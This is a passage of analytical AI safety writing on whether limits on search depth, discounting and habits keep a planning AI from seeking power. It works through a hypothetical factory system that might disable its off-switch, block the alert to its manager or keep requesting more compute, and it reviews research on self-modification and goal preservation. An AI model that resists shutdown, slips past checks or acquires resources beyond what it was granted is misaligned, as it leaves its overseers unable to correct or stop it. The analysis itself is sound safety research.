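Most real choices involve giving something up, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose the factory system can have one of two kinds of influence over the four outcomes. It can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise any one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. A system that values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1 expects to get 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising a good one. A system that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 expects to get 1/3 from ruling out one of the others and 1/2 from raising its favourite. We therefore can't predict which option a system will choose without knowing what it values.

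The uncertainty shrinks as the power on offer grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent is already doing very well or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It may predict rather little if they are among many rivals, none of which can hope to dominate, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

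His agents are perfect maximisers that see the whole decision tree. For a brain-like AI with limited search, his reasoning would apply mainly to small gains such as wider access, which have almost no downside and leave every option open. Such an AI probably wouldn't find a path to near-absolute power, because it would take too many moves.

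## What more thinking time and computing power change

A factory system that can examine 1,000 sequences of moves will not find a six-move plan for the off-switch by exhaustive search, because there are a million possible sequences. The counter-case is that this protection fades as the system gets more thinking time and faster computers. But extra computation affects some of the limits far more than others.

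### What a thousand times more computation buys

A planner that checks every sequence of actions can look log N / log b steps ahead, where N is the number of sequences it can evaluate and b is the number of options at each step. With ten options, 1,000 times as much computation adds three steps. With thirty options it adds about two, and with two options about ten. Doubling the computation when there are ten options adds only 0.3 of a step.

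This growth is slow, but the plan for the switch is short. If the system needs one second to check all 1,000 three-move sequences, checking every six-move sequence would take 17 minutes, which it could spare overnight. Nine moves would take about 12 days and twelve moves about 32 years. A twelve-move scheme therefore stays out of reach of exhaustive search even on much faster machines, but a six-move scheme is out of reach only while the system has to answer quickly.

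Instead of checking everything, the system might think of plans one at a time, as people do. If each plan it thinks of has a chance p of being a workable power grab, then after N plans

chance of having found one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance that a single plan works | After 1,000 plans | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
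| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

While the chance is small, doubling the number of plans doubles it. The plans can also come from several systems. A thousand copies that each think of 1,000 plans have a 63 per cent chance between them.

If the system picked its moves at random, finding a plan this way would be no quicker than checking every sequence. But a brain-like AI would mostly propose moves that have worked before. If it proposes the right next move half the time, it will find a twelve-move plan about once in 4,096 attempts. How easily it finds a plan therefore depends at least as much on its training as on the plan's length.

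Training can also make a plan rare. In an earlier example, ten penalties left the system thinking of borrowing someone's login in about one stalled job in 10,000. This protects well when the system has one idea per job, but if a faster computer lets it have 10,000 ideas per job, it will think of the login in 63 per cent of stalled jobs. Ten more penalties beforehand would have cut that chance to about 0.1 per cent. But the engineers can only penalise a thought when it occurs, and at one idea per job they would wait about 10,000 stalled jobs for the next opportunity.

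A system will never come up with a plan that has a probability of exactly zero, however long it thinks. But the usual output layer of a neural network gives every option a probability above zero, though it may be tiny, as Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Engineers can get a true zero by removing the option itself. For example, if the off-switch is a mechanical breaker with no connection to any computer, the system can't disable it over the network, although it might still persuade a technician to disable it.

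### Looking a long way ahead along one path

Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation only when the planner compares every choice along the way. Predicting the results of a single course of action takes much less. For example, the system can imagine a year of running the line as usual with 52 weekly predictions.

A planner will disable the switch only if it predicts some benefit, and a critic that has never experienced a shutdown may not predict any. Suppose the system's world model includes the 1 in 200 chance each week that the manager uses the switch. One imagined year then has a 23 per cent chance of containing a shutdown. If the system imagines five years separately, the chance that at least one contains a shutdown is 73 per cent, and with twenty it is over 99 per cent. Those twenty years take 1,040 predictions, and they would give the system a reason to look for a way to protect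 itself. So a modest amount of extra computation can supply the motive, even when the plan is hard to find. If the world model leaves out the manager's habits, the system won't predict a shutdown however many years it imagines.

Steep discounting is the only limit in the protective argument that more computation does not weaken, provided that nobody changes the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.9 per step, a scheme that takes 50 steps and then multiplies reward by ten is worth about 5 per cent as much as carrying on as before. A faster computer would calculate that figure more accurately, but the system would still reject the scheme.

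### Practice makes people plan further

Although people can't add processors, they can practise. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game like noughts and crosses, played on a 4-by-9 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to look ahead.

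The researchers inferred how people planned from the moves they chose. They built a program that extends the most promising line of play first, drops poor branches and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. They then adjusted its settings to match each player's choices as closely as possible. A player's planning depth was measured as the length of the best line that the adjusted program finds.

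Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. They planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session, or roughly one move deeper over the whole experiment. They also played faster, so the extra depth must have come from using their thinking time better. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The researchers attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The same pattern appeared in 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

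Thinking time by itself helped less. Another thirty people played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, picked at random for each game. With a longer limit, players looked further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more. A computer would presumably overlook less, so these results probably understate how much it would gain from extra time.

The program fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that players plan the later moves only loosely, and that the program often keeps searching after its decision has settled. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required best matched people's first plans, at every depth from one to eight. But these are games with clear rules.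 *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that newcomers to a game rely on quick, shallow simulation, and uses a search about five moves deep to represent experts with hours of practice. Taking control of an off-switch would be similarly new to the factory system unless it had practised in simulation.

### Planning more when more is at stake

To test their proposal that people plan when the extra reward is worth the effort, Kool and colleagues (2017) needed a task in which planning earns more reward. Planning barely helps in the original two-step task, because the payouts are too hard to predict and the first choice matters too little. A previous experiment with 197 players found no reliable link between how much they planned and how much they won.

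In the newer task, each round starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. The amount of treasure on each planet slowly changes. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair and finds a lot of treasure, and the next round starts with the other pair. A habitual player has learned nothing about these ships from the last round, but a planner knows which one flies to the same planet and takes that ship. Players who planned more won more in this task.

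The researchers then told players before each round whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. They estimated each player's reliance on planning on a scale from 0 (all habit) to 1 (all planning). Among 98 players of the newer task, the median rose from 0.65 in normal rounds to 0.87 in high-stakes rounds. Among another 100 people who played the original task with the same bonuses, the medians were 0.17 and 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kool and colleagues found that these players did pay attention to the stakes, since their choices became more consistent in high-stakes rounds. So people plan more at high stakes only when planning can win them more.

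If a brain-like AI weighed the benefit of planning against the computing time required in this way, more computing power would shift it towards planning. Suppose planning improves a decision by 2 points in normal conditions and by 10 when the stakes are five times as high, and takes computing time worth 4 points. The system would plan only when the stakes are high. If a better computer reduced the value of that time to 1 point, the system would plan in both cases and rely on habit only where planning gains almost nothing.

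People plan less when they have less capacity to spare. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an experiment in which players showed virtually no planning in rounds where they had to remember two numbers while they chose. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* reports that people plan more as a task gets more complex, but fall back on habit when it is both complex and uncertain. A plan for the switch would probably be both complex and uncertain, so people may well give up on such plans. A system with more computing power to spare would have less need to give up.

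A system can also use extra time to form habits. Kool and colleagues describe an idea from reinforcement learning called Dyna, in which an agent uses spare time to run its world model and learns from the imagined results as if they had really happened. Animals may do something similar, since brain cells that represent places replay sequences during rest and sleep. A factory system that did this on idle nights could practise a plan hundreds of times in its world model, so the plan could already be a habit by the time the system acted.

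### What search adds to a trained network

In board games, programmers can cleanly measure what search adds to cached skill by turning the search off. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Its search then explores those moves and uses the network's estimates to value the positions it reaches.

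The program had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most likely, without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. If the Elo scale holds over so wide a gap, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

During training, the program explored only about 1,600 continuations per move. In a position with 250 legal moves, that isn't enough to check all 62,500 sequences of two moves. The program could look further ahead because its network was good at suggesting which moves to consider, so it ignored most of the others. Better learned judgement therefore works like extra computing power. If a factory system learned to discard seven of its ten options at each step, 1,000 evaluations would cover every remaining sequence of six moves, since 3⁶ is 729. But if the plan for the switch was among the discarded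 options, the system would be less likely to find it than before.

Search was also used to train the network. After each game, DeepMind's training method adjusted the network to suggest the moves that search had favored, so it could later suggest them without searching. Without search, the trained network was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors. This weakens the protective argument's separation between steps 2 and 3, because a plan found once through search can become a habit, and after that it takes almost no computation to find.

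Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program has the exact rules and can simulate a move perfectly. A factory system's model of its manager will contain mistakes, and extra search can't correct them. It may even make their effects worse, because it makes the system better at finding plans its critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but the critic rates it above every good one. A system that picks the highest-rated of ten plans will choose such a plan about once in 1,000 decisions, while a system that picks the highest-rated of 10,000 will do so 63 per cent of the time.

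### Strong play without search

Since AlphaGo Zero, researchers have built chess networks that play very well without a search program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a large network that does most of its planning computation during training, leaving little to compute during a game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break down, and finds the only move that saves the draw. A search program might have to look many moves ahead to establish that the fortress holds.

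Researchers disagree about how strong these networks are. The second of these papers calls the amortized-planning program's play "grandmaster-level". Miłosz and colleagues avoid that word because the same program was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people but 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. Nobody has tested such networks against people at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

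A network without a search program may still look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. They could read a later move of the winning line from the network's internal activity while it was choosing the first move. When they disturbed its representation of the square where that later move would land, its choice of first move changed much more than when they disturbed most other squares. They don't know exactly how the network looks ahead, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

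Limiting a brain-like AI's search to three moves would not necessarily limit its foresight to three moves, because its actor is a trained network and might have learned to look ahead within a single step.

### Good moves that the network rejects

Leela's chess network doesn't always play the winning move, even when its look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose a different one.

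The researchers found that look-ahead worked much as usual in those positions. But in a set of 8,648 of these puzzles, 87 per cent involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its later layers gave more weight to safe play. When the researchers shifted its activity away from that preference, the network played the winning move in 72 per cent of the puzzles.

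This system has worked out a bold plan but holds back because of what it has learned about bold plans in general. A defender of the protective argument could hope for something similar in the factory, where years of penalties might leave the system with a preference for cautious actions strong enough to keep it from acting on a clever scheme.

But a little more computation would overcome this particular restraint. The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles its estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it played. A planner that looked one move ahead and compared those two positions would have picked the winning move nearly every time. The network was cautious only in the moves it chose without searching ahead, not in how it evaluated positions. Restraint in the factory would survive extra planning only if the engineers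 had trained it into the critic as well as the actor.

Miłosz and colleagues found that further training can also undo such caution, within limits. They trained a strong chess network through about 2,000 rounds of self-play without search, rewarding it for results and penalising it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. Accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. The right move had been the original network's second choice in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed, and training promoted such moves. Training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

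This kind of learning gives credit only to moves the system tries, so a power-seeking option that training has made very rare may remain rare during later training. This supports the argument that habits limit power-seeking. However, the finding comes from one network and a short training run without search. A planner that examines thousands of options before acting can find one that its habits would rarely suggest.

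### Longer reasoning in language models

Today's language models are not brain-like in Byrnes's sense, since much of their ability comes from imitating human text. But developers can let them think for longer by having them write out more reasoning before they answer, so they provide some evidence about how extra thinking affects a system's behaviour.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of such models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. They split a model's error into two parts:

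error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the factory needs 100 parts. A system that always orders 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A system that orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its average order is right, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

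The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, software repairs and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Within a single question, a model's longer answers were about as accurate as its shorter ones but more incoherent. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones.

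Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would support the protective argument, because a plan for the off-switch needs six moves that all serve the same goal, and a system whose aims change as it thinks may never complete them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an answer may run long when the model is already confused. When the researchers gave the models a bigger reasoning budget, as more computing power would, the models performed better, and all except Sonnet 4 became slightly less incoherent. Averaging several attempts helped more, with 32 attempts reducing the variance to about a thirty-second of its original size. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for actions, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try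 again. But a brain-like AI with a good world model could simulate the 32 attempts and then act once.

Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If bias² falls from 50 to 2 and variance falls from 50 to 8, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the system has become much better at hitting its target. In most of the tests, an error means missing a target that the researchers chose. A factory system that disabled its off switch to keep the line moving would be hitting its target, so its power-seeking would not count as an error. Hägele and colleagues also expect that where developers specify the goal badly, that mistake would dominate as models improve. They measured models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

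### Reasons that turn up later

A system that thinks for longer may also find reasons to drop a plan. Suppose it first plans to change the switch's setting at night, so that it can expect to run for 52 weeks of the coming year instead of 45.7. After more thought, it realises that the safety computer sends the manager a message whenever a setting changes, and that she would then turn the system off for good. If the chance that she reads the message that night is more than about 12 per cent, the plan is worse than doing nothing.

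Even more thought might show the system how to block the message. Whether longer thinking makes it safer therefore depends partly on the factory's checks. If every route to the switch leaves a trace that the engineers check, the system will keep finding that its schemes fail, and the more accurately it plans, the more reliably it will leave the switch alone. But if the checks have a gap, the system will eventually find it.

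Moral reasons are different, because the system has to care about them as well as notice them. More time to think about robbing a bank will only remind Thorstad of the people it would hurt. A system rewarded only for throughput might foresee that a worker could get trapped in a machine that nobody can stop, but it would count the accident as a few hours of lost output. Extra thought would be a safeguard in a system that did care about the workers or the manager. Such a system could recognise, for instance, that a harmless-sounding proposal to tidy up access rights would leave the manager unable to intervene.

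Reflection gives people time to think of objections, but Phillips and Cushman found that it also weakens their quick, automatic sense that immoral acts aren't possible. A machine that lost this sense and had no considered objections to replace it would be less restrained after thinking than before.

The risk also depends on how consistently a system objects to harmful plans. Suppose it rejects a harmful plan 99.9 per cent of the time. If its lapses are random and it considers 1,000 such plans, it has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If it rejects them all for the same settled reason, considering 1,000 is no more dangerous than considering one. Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected many times, and its response changed with nearly every attempt, which suggests random variation in at least one current model.

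## Self-improvement and the pressure to remove limits

Extra thinking time and faster computers don't change a system's design, so a planner that stops at large losses will still stop at them on a faster machine. But the design could change if the system rewrites its own code or outgrows its limits by learning on the job, or if its developers build the next version without them.

### Why a system might rewrite itself

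Omohundro argues that improving an algorithm is unusually attractive because the benefit recurs at every later step. Suppose the factory system makes 100 parts a week, and a better scheduling program would add one part a week from next week onwards. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 a week, the extra parts are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 parts made now, so it would be worth losing almost a week's production to write the program. If γ is 0.9, the extra parts are worth 9, or about 15 hours' production. A system that discounts the future more heavily has less reason to improve itself, but it still has some.

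Omohundro also thinks that competition pushes agents to become more rational. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They would drive in circles, using up time and fuel without being better off. Economic rivals and competing species look for flaws like this and exploit them. But competition pushes agents to fix only the flaws that rivals are currently exploiting. A system that could examine its own design could look for all of its flaws, and would have a reason to fix any that were easy to fix.

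He doubts that barriers would help for long. If engineers deny the system access to its code, getting access becomes another problem for it to solve. If they give it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a separate program to do the calculations it can't do. He points out that people can barely alter their own brains, yet they use therapy, drugs and exercise to improve themselves, and in 2008 they supported an $8 billion self-improvement industry. The size of that industry shows that people want to improve even with the usual human limits, but not whether they succeed.

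### Systems that settle for good enough

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a system that stops searching once it finds a good enough plan might still have a reason to search harder. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a target, while a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score. A maximiser's choices have expected scores at least as high as a satisficer's, so one way for a satisficer to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser.

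A reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected number to 9.

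Sally could also decide in advance to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that a satisficer able to choose whole strategies would often act like a maximiser anyway. Another reader wanted to cap the value of paperclips at 9, so that the tenth was worth nothing. Sally would then expect 8.5 either way and have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded score, and they agreed that they differed only over terminology.

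The post's title is too strong for a satisficer that already meets its target, because becoming a maximiser is then one of many acceptable options. If the factory system meets a target of 95 per cent running time, nothing pushes it to search harder. But if the company raises the target to 99 per cent and no three-move plan reaches that, searching further ahead becomes one of the few ways to succeed.

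### Judging a change before making it

Whether a system would make a particular change depends on how it predicts and scores the result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. Suppose each of them runs the factory and finds a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every outcome the highest score.

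- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. It uses the command, because it will then get full marks whatever the factory produces.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that the change won't affect its later choices. It sees no difference between using the command and leaving it alone, so it might use it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goal and predicts how its altered self would behave. It foresees that production would fall, so it doesn't use the command.

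Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will only make changes that leave it performing just as well by its original goal. Keeping a goal therefore takes foresight about how changing oneself will affect one's later behaviour. A brain-like AI whose world model included the machines and the staff, but not its own program, would be like their ignorant agent, which lacks that foresight. Everitt and colleagues also note that realistic agents would resist engineers who tried to correct their goals. Some might even add a limit by no longer exploring, because trying things at random lowers the expected score.

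Perfect choice matters to this result. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that can choose an option worth up to ε less than the best one. After t steps in which it was free to modify itself, the value it could have lost is at most about

ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)

The most the agent can lose is everything it could have earned from then on, if it can earn at most 1 per step. The loss grows over time because the agent gives little weight to damage in the distant future, so a slightly careless agent may accept a change that does great harm later. With ε at 0.01 and the discount factor γ at 0.9, the agent could lose everything by step 67. With γ at 0.99, this would take about 900 steps, so short horizons make careless self-modification more dangerous.

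This is the worst case, in which an agent can change anything about itself and nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They also found that agents with slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factors don't get steadily worse if they choose perfectly. For the factory, the result suggests that a limited system that edits itself might wreck its own planning before it gained any power, but it might equally wreck whatever had made it leave the switch alone.

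According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent that judges changes to itself by its present standards will not choose to alter its discount factor, γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 a day and the agent can have 10 parts tomorrow or 100 in ten days. It values these at 5 and about 0.1, so it takes the 10. If it raised γ to 0.99, it would later wait for the 100 in choices like this. By its present standards, waiting would be a mistake, so it leaves γ alone.

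The human pattern of impatience is less stable. Someone who prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 will probably take the £100 when day 30 comes. If they could rewrite themselves today, they would have a reason to stop their later self from doing that. Tětek and colleagues note that only discounting at a constant rate keeps preferences consistent over time. A brain-like AI that discounted as people do would therefore have a reason to remove its own tendency to procrastinate.

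### Must an agent keep its goals?

All this assumes that agents try to keep their present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. Instrumental rationality means taking the means to the goals one has. The factory system is not neglecting its production goal while it still has it, and once it has dropped the goal, it has no such goal left to neglect. So dropping the goal does not make the system irrational at any point.

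In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a reader called the paper's argument a debate over words. He said the agents he fears want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. The complaint has some merit, because Southan, Ward and Semler ask what an agent rationally must do, while a brain-like AI's behaviour depends on how its planner compares options. If the AI predicts that production will fall after its goal changes, and its critic scores plans by production, it will reject the change even if no principle of rationality requires it to.

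If the objection does hold for some systems, it has mixed effects on safety. A system with no reason to protect its goals would let engineers correct them, but it would also have no reason to protect its impatience or an aversion that engineers had trained into it.

### Too limited to remove its limits

Cognitive enhancement is on Bostrom's list of widely useful means, so rewriting oneself to plan better is a convergent strategy. Using Omohundro's self-improvement argument against the claim that limits protect against power-seeking is therefore circular, because it assumes that a system too limited to find convergent strategies will find the one that removes its limits. Omohundro himself says that a system needs at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

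*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes the related objection that the algorithms people use for specific optimisation problems have no meaning outside the search space people define for them. A chess program searches among chess moves, and editing its own code is not a chess move, so more computing power won't make it edit its code. This is a good reply to Omohundro's chess robot example if the robot is an ordinary chess program, but a weaker reply to concerns about a brain-like AI, which would learn its own model of the world. That model would include the computer it runs on as one more machine in the factory, like conveyor 3.

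The system needs more foresight to remove some limits than others. Search depth may be a single number in a settings file, which the system could change from 3 to 6 with one edit if it had access to the file and enough computing time. Learned pruning is much harder to change. Byrnes imagines a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, which people could understand only through a huge research project. The system would have the same trouble understanding its own habits of thought.

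Some limits also make their own harm hard to detect. In the three-shift example, the planner that stopped searching at a loss of 70 ended up 30 worse off. Because it never searched past the loss, its records contain no sign that it missed anything. A shortage of computing time is easier to notice, because schedules come out late.

The easiest first step is probably to ask for more computing power. Suppose the system asks the company to double its computing budget whenever schedules are late, and the schedules improve the same day each time. Reward would strengthen the request, as it strengthens requests for wider access. After ten doublings, the system could evaluate about a million sequences instead of 1,000, enough to search six moves ahead, even though no request required planning more than one move ahead. But its budget would have grown from £5 a day to £5,120, and someone in accounts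 would probably question the increase.

The circularity objection is therefore strongest for changes to pruning and to which options a system never considers, and much weaker where each small improvement is quickly rewarded.

### Practice

Learning can also extend what a system can do without anyone editing its code. Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician who tries a proof strategy, fails, and is then less likely to try it on a similar problem. He thinks people become experts at anything from piano to law through countless repetitions of this kind of reinforcement learning. Experts still need it because each new case differs a little from the last.

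In chess, practice extends how far a player can plan. A beginner has to work out a four-move checkmate one move at a time. A player who has seen it often recognises the position where it starts and can concentrate on reaching that position. If she can look four moves ahead, she can now plan a checkmate eight moves away. Under the plan-until-habit rule, her search stops at a position whose cached value already includes the checkmate.

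Practice also frees computing time. Suppose the factory system makes 100 decisions an hour and can evaluate 100,000 sequences in that time, or 1,000 for each decision. If 90 of the decisions become habits, it can evaluate 10,000 sequences for each of the other ten. With ten options at each step, it can then look four moves ahead instead of three. New routines add options, which reduces the number of steps it can search. With ten routines and ten basic moves, it has 20 options at each step, and 1,000 sequences cover only about 2.3 steps. But if each routine replaces three basic moves, two steps can cover six moves.

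An agent can speed all this up by replaying situations in its world model while idle. If a habit needs 20 repetitions and the situation arises once a week, learning it takes 20 weeks, but with replay it might take an evening.

Practice can entrench restraint in the same way. If every imagined route to the switch ends with the manager catching the system and turning it off for good, the critic learns to give those routes a low value, and avoiding them becomes an effortless habit. But the manager might retire and be replaced by someone who never reads the alerts. A rat that relies on cached values has to press the lever again to learn that things have changed, whereas a system with replay can add the new manager to its world model and rehearse. Its restraint would then fade without a single real attempt, so engineers would have nothing to notice or penalise.

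### What impressive feats require

Developers could remove the limits themselves, on purpose or as a side effect of making the system more useful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes gives a four-step argument that they will have to remove them to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

1. An AI that runs innovative companies for years, or invents new sciences, does things that random actions would almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
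2. In practice there are only two explanations. Either the AI copies what skilled people would do, or it is a consequentialist, with desires about the future and a search for actions that fulfil them.
3. Copying can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done.
4. AI that can go far beyond it would be worth a fortune, so sooner or later someone will build the consequentialist kind.

Byrnes then argues that such an AI would be ruthless unless its programmers found a way to prevent it. The case against the protective argument depends only on developers being unable to keep limits that get in the way of the feats they are paying for, so it could hold even if Byrnes is wrong about ruthlessness.

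Step 1 is hard to dispute, since random moves would almost never complete even the six-move plan for the switch.

Step 2 drew the most criticism. A reader asked how anyone knows that these are the only two explanations, and another answered that decades of research have produced no other method that works. Byrnes accepts that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. If another approach looked promising, he says, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is reasonable evidence about the approaches that exist now, but weaker evidence about what people might invent.

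Byrnes uses "consequentialist" to cover reinforcement learning as well as planning, so the term could include an agent like the hide-and-seek players, which were trained by reward without a planner. Step 2 therefore doesn't show that a capable AI must search deeply. The need for deep search comes from the kind of feat in step 1, because habits are little help in building a company or a science that nobody has built before.

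Byrnes proposes testing step 3 by leaving millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they make the kind of progress people have made since 30,000 BC. He thinks language models as we know them could not make such progress. He made that judgement in February 2026, and models have improved since.

His reason is that the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. If each new idea depends on the previous one and 1 per cent of them are wrong, a chain of 100 ideas has only a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. So something has to test ideas against results, and Byrnes thinks this amounts to giving the models an objective. He expects that, over centuries, this objective would outweigh what they originally learned from people.

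One reader replied that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate their ability to invent things, so if a model in the box invented nothing, that would show only that it imitated people poorly. Byrnes answered that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not how the person changes during that month. Another reader suggested that developers keep training the model's character as it learns. If pretraining supplies one unit of data and each later period adds another, pretraining's share falls to 1 per cent after 99 periods. If a tenth of each new unit is character training, character training remains a tenth of the new data. It is unknown whether that would be enough to preserve the model's character.

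Some results can also be tested quickly. A program can check a mathematical proof within minutes, so a system trained on those checks might never need to care about next year. A company's success takes years to judge. Step 3 therefore creates more pressure to lengthen short horizons when the AI has to run a business than when it has to prove theorems.

Byrnes has described results that would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and it still wasn't ruthless.

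Some readers were more hopeful about step 4, which concerns incentives. One expected customers to refuse AI that behaves badly, forcing companies to fix it. That might work for behaviour customers can see, but a factory owner has no reason to refuse a system because it plans further ahead. Another reader suggested checking each plan in the world model before the AI carries it out. Byrnes replied that a human-like AI would consult its world model about five times a second. If a person needed a minute to check each plan, one system would need 300 inspectors, and a rival without inspectors would pull ahead.

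### Limits that developers can work around

Byrnes himself also appeals to human limits. He claims that a clever person with a ruthless drive to have many grandchildren would have more of them than a person with ordinary feelings, because the ruthless person could copy any strategy that worked. He offers two reasons why evolution gave people love and curiosity instead. Evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain, and people aren't good enough at long-term planning to be very effective ruthless consequentialists. He thinks neither reason would apply to an advanced AI. A defender of the protective argument could accept the second reason for people but ask why a brain-like AI would plan so much better. Byrnes would have to answer that developers will make it do so.

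Developers may not have to remove these limits to build very powerful AI. Byrnes points out that Jeff Bezos earned $250 billion, so a company that ran 100 AIs of his ability could in principle earn $25 trillion over 20 years. Stalin gained dictatorial control over 200 million people. Both men had human habits and human search depth. They are rare cases picked in hindsight, and each relied on many other people, but developers who found an unusually talented AI could copy it. Byrnes thinks that anyone able to build one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them, working together at superhuman speed. No copy would have to search more deeply than von Neumann did.

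### How fast the limits could go

If each improvement helped a system make the next one, the limits could disappear quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the strongest version of this idea, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it relies on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported.

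The main assumption concerns what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, which is how hard a system is to improve:

rate of improvement = effort applied/recalcitrance

Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, so that the effort going into improvement grows in proportion to its capability. Its capability starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 a year.

| What happens to recalcitrance each time capability doubles | Capability after ten years |
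|---|---|
| It halves | Passes every finite level within the first year |
| It stays the same | About 22,000 |
| It doubles | 11 |
| It quadruples | 4.6 |

Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as capability rises, because he took past progress in hardware and software to have doubled intelligence every 18 months. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising. Planning by exhaustive search fits his view, since 1,000 times as much computation lets the factory system plan only three moves further ahead.

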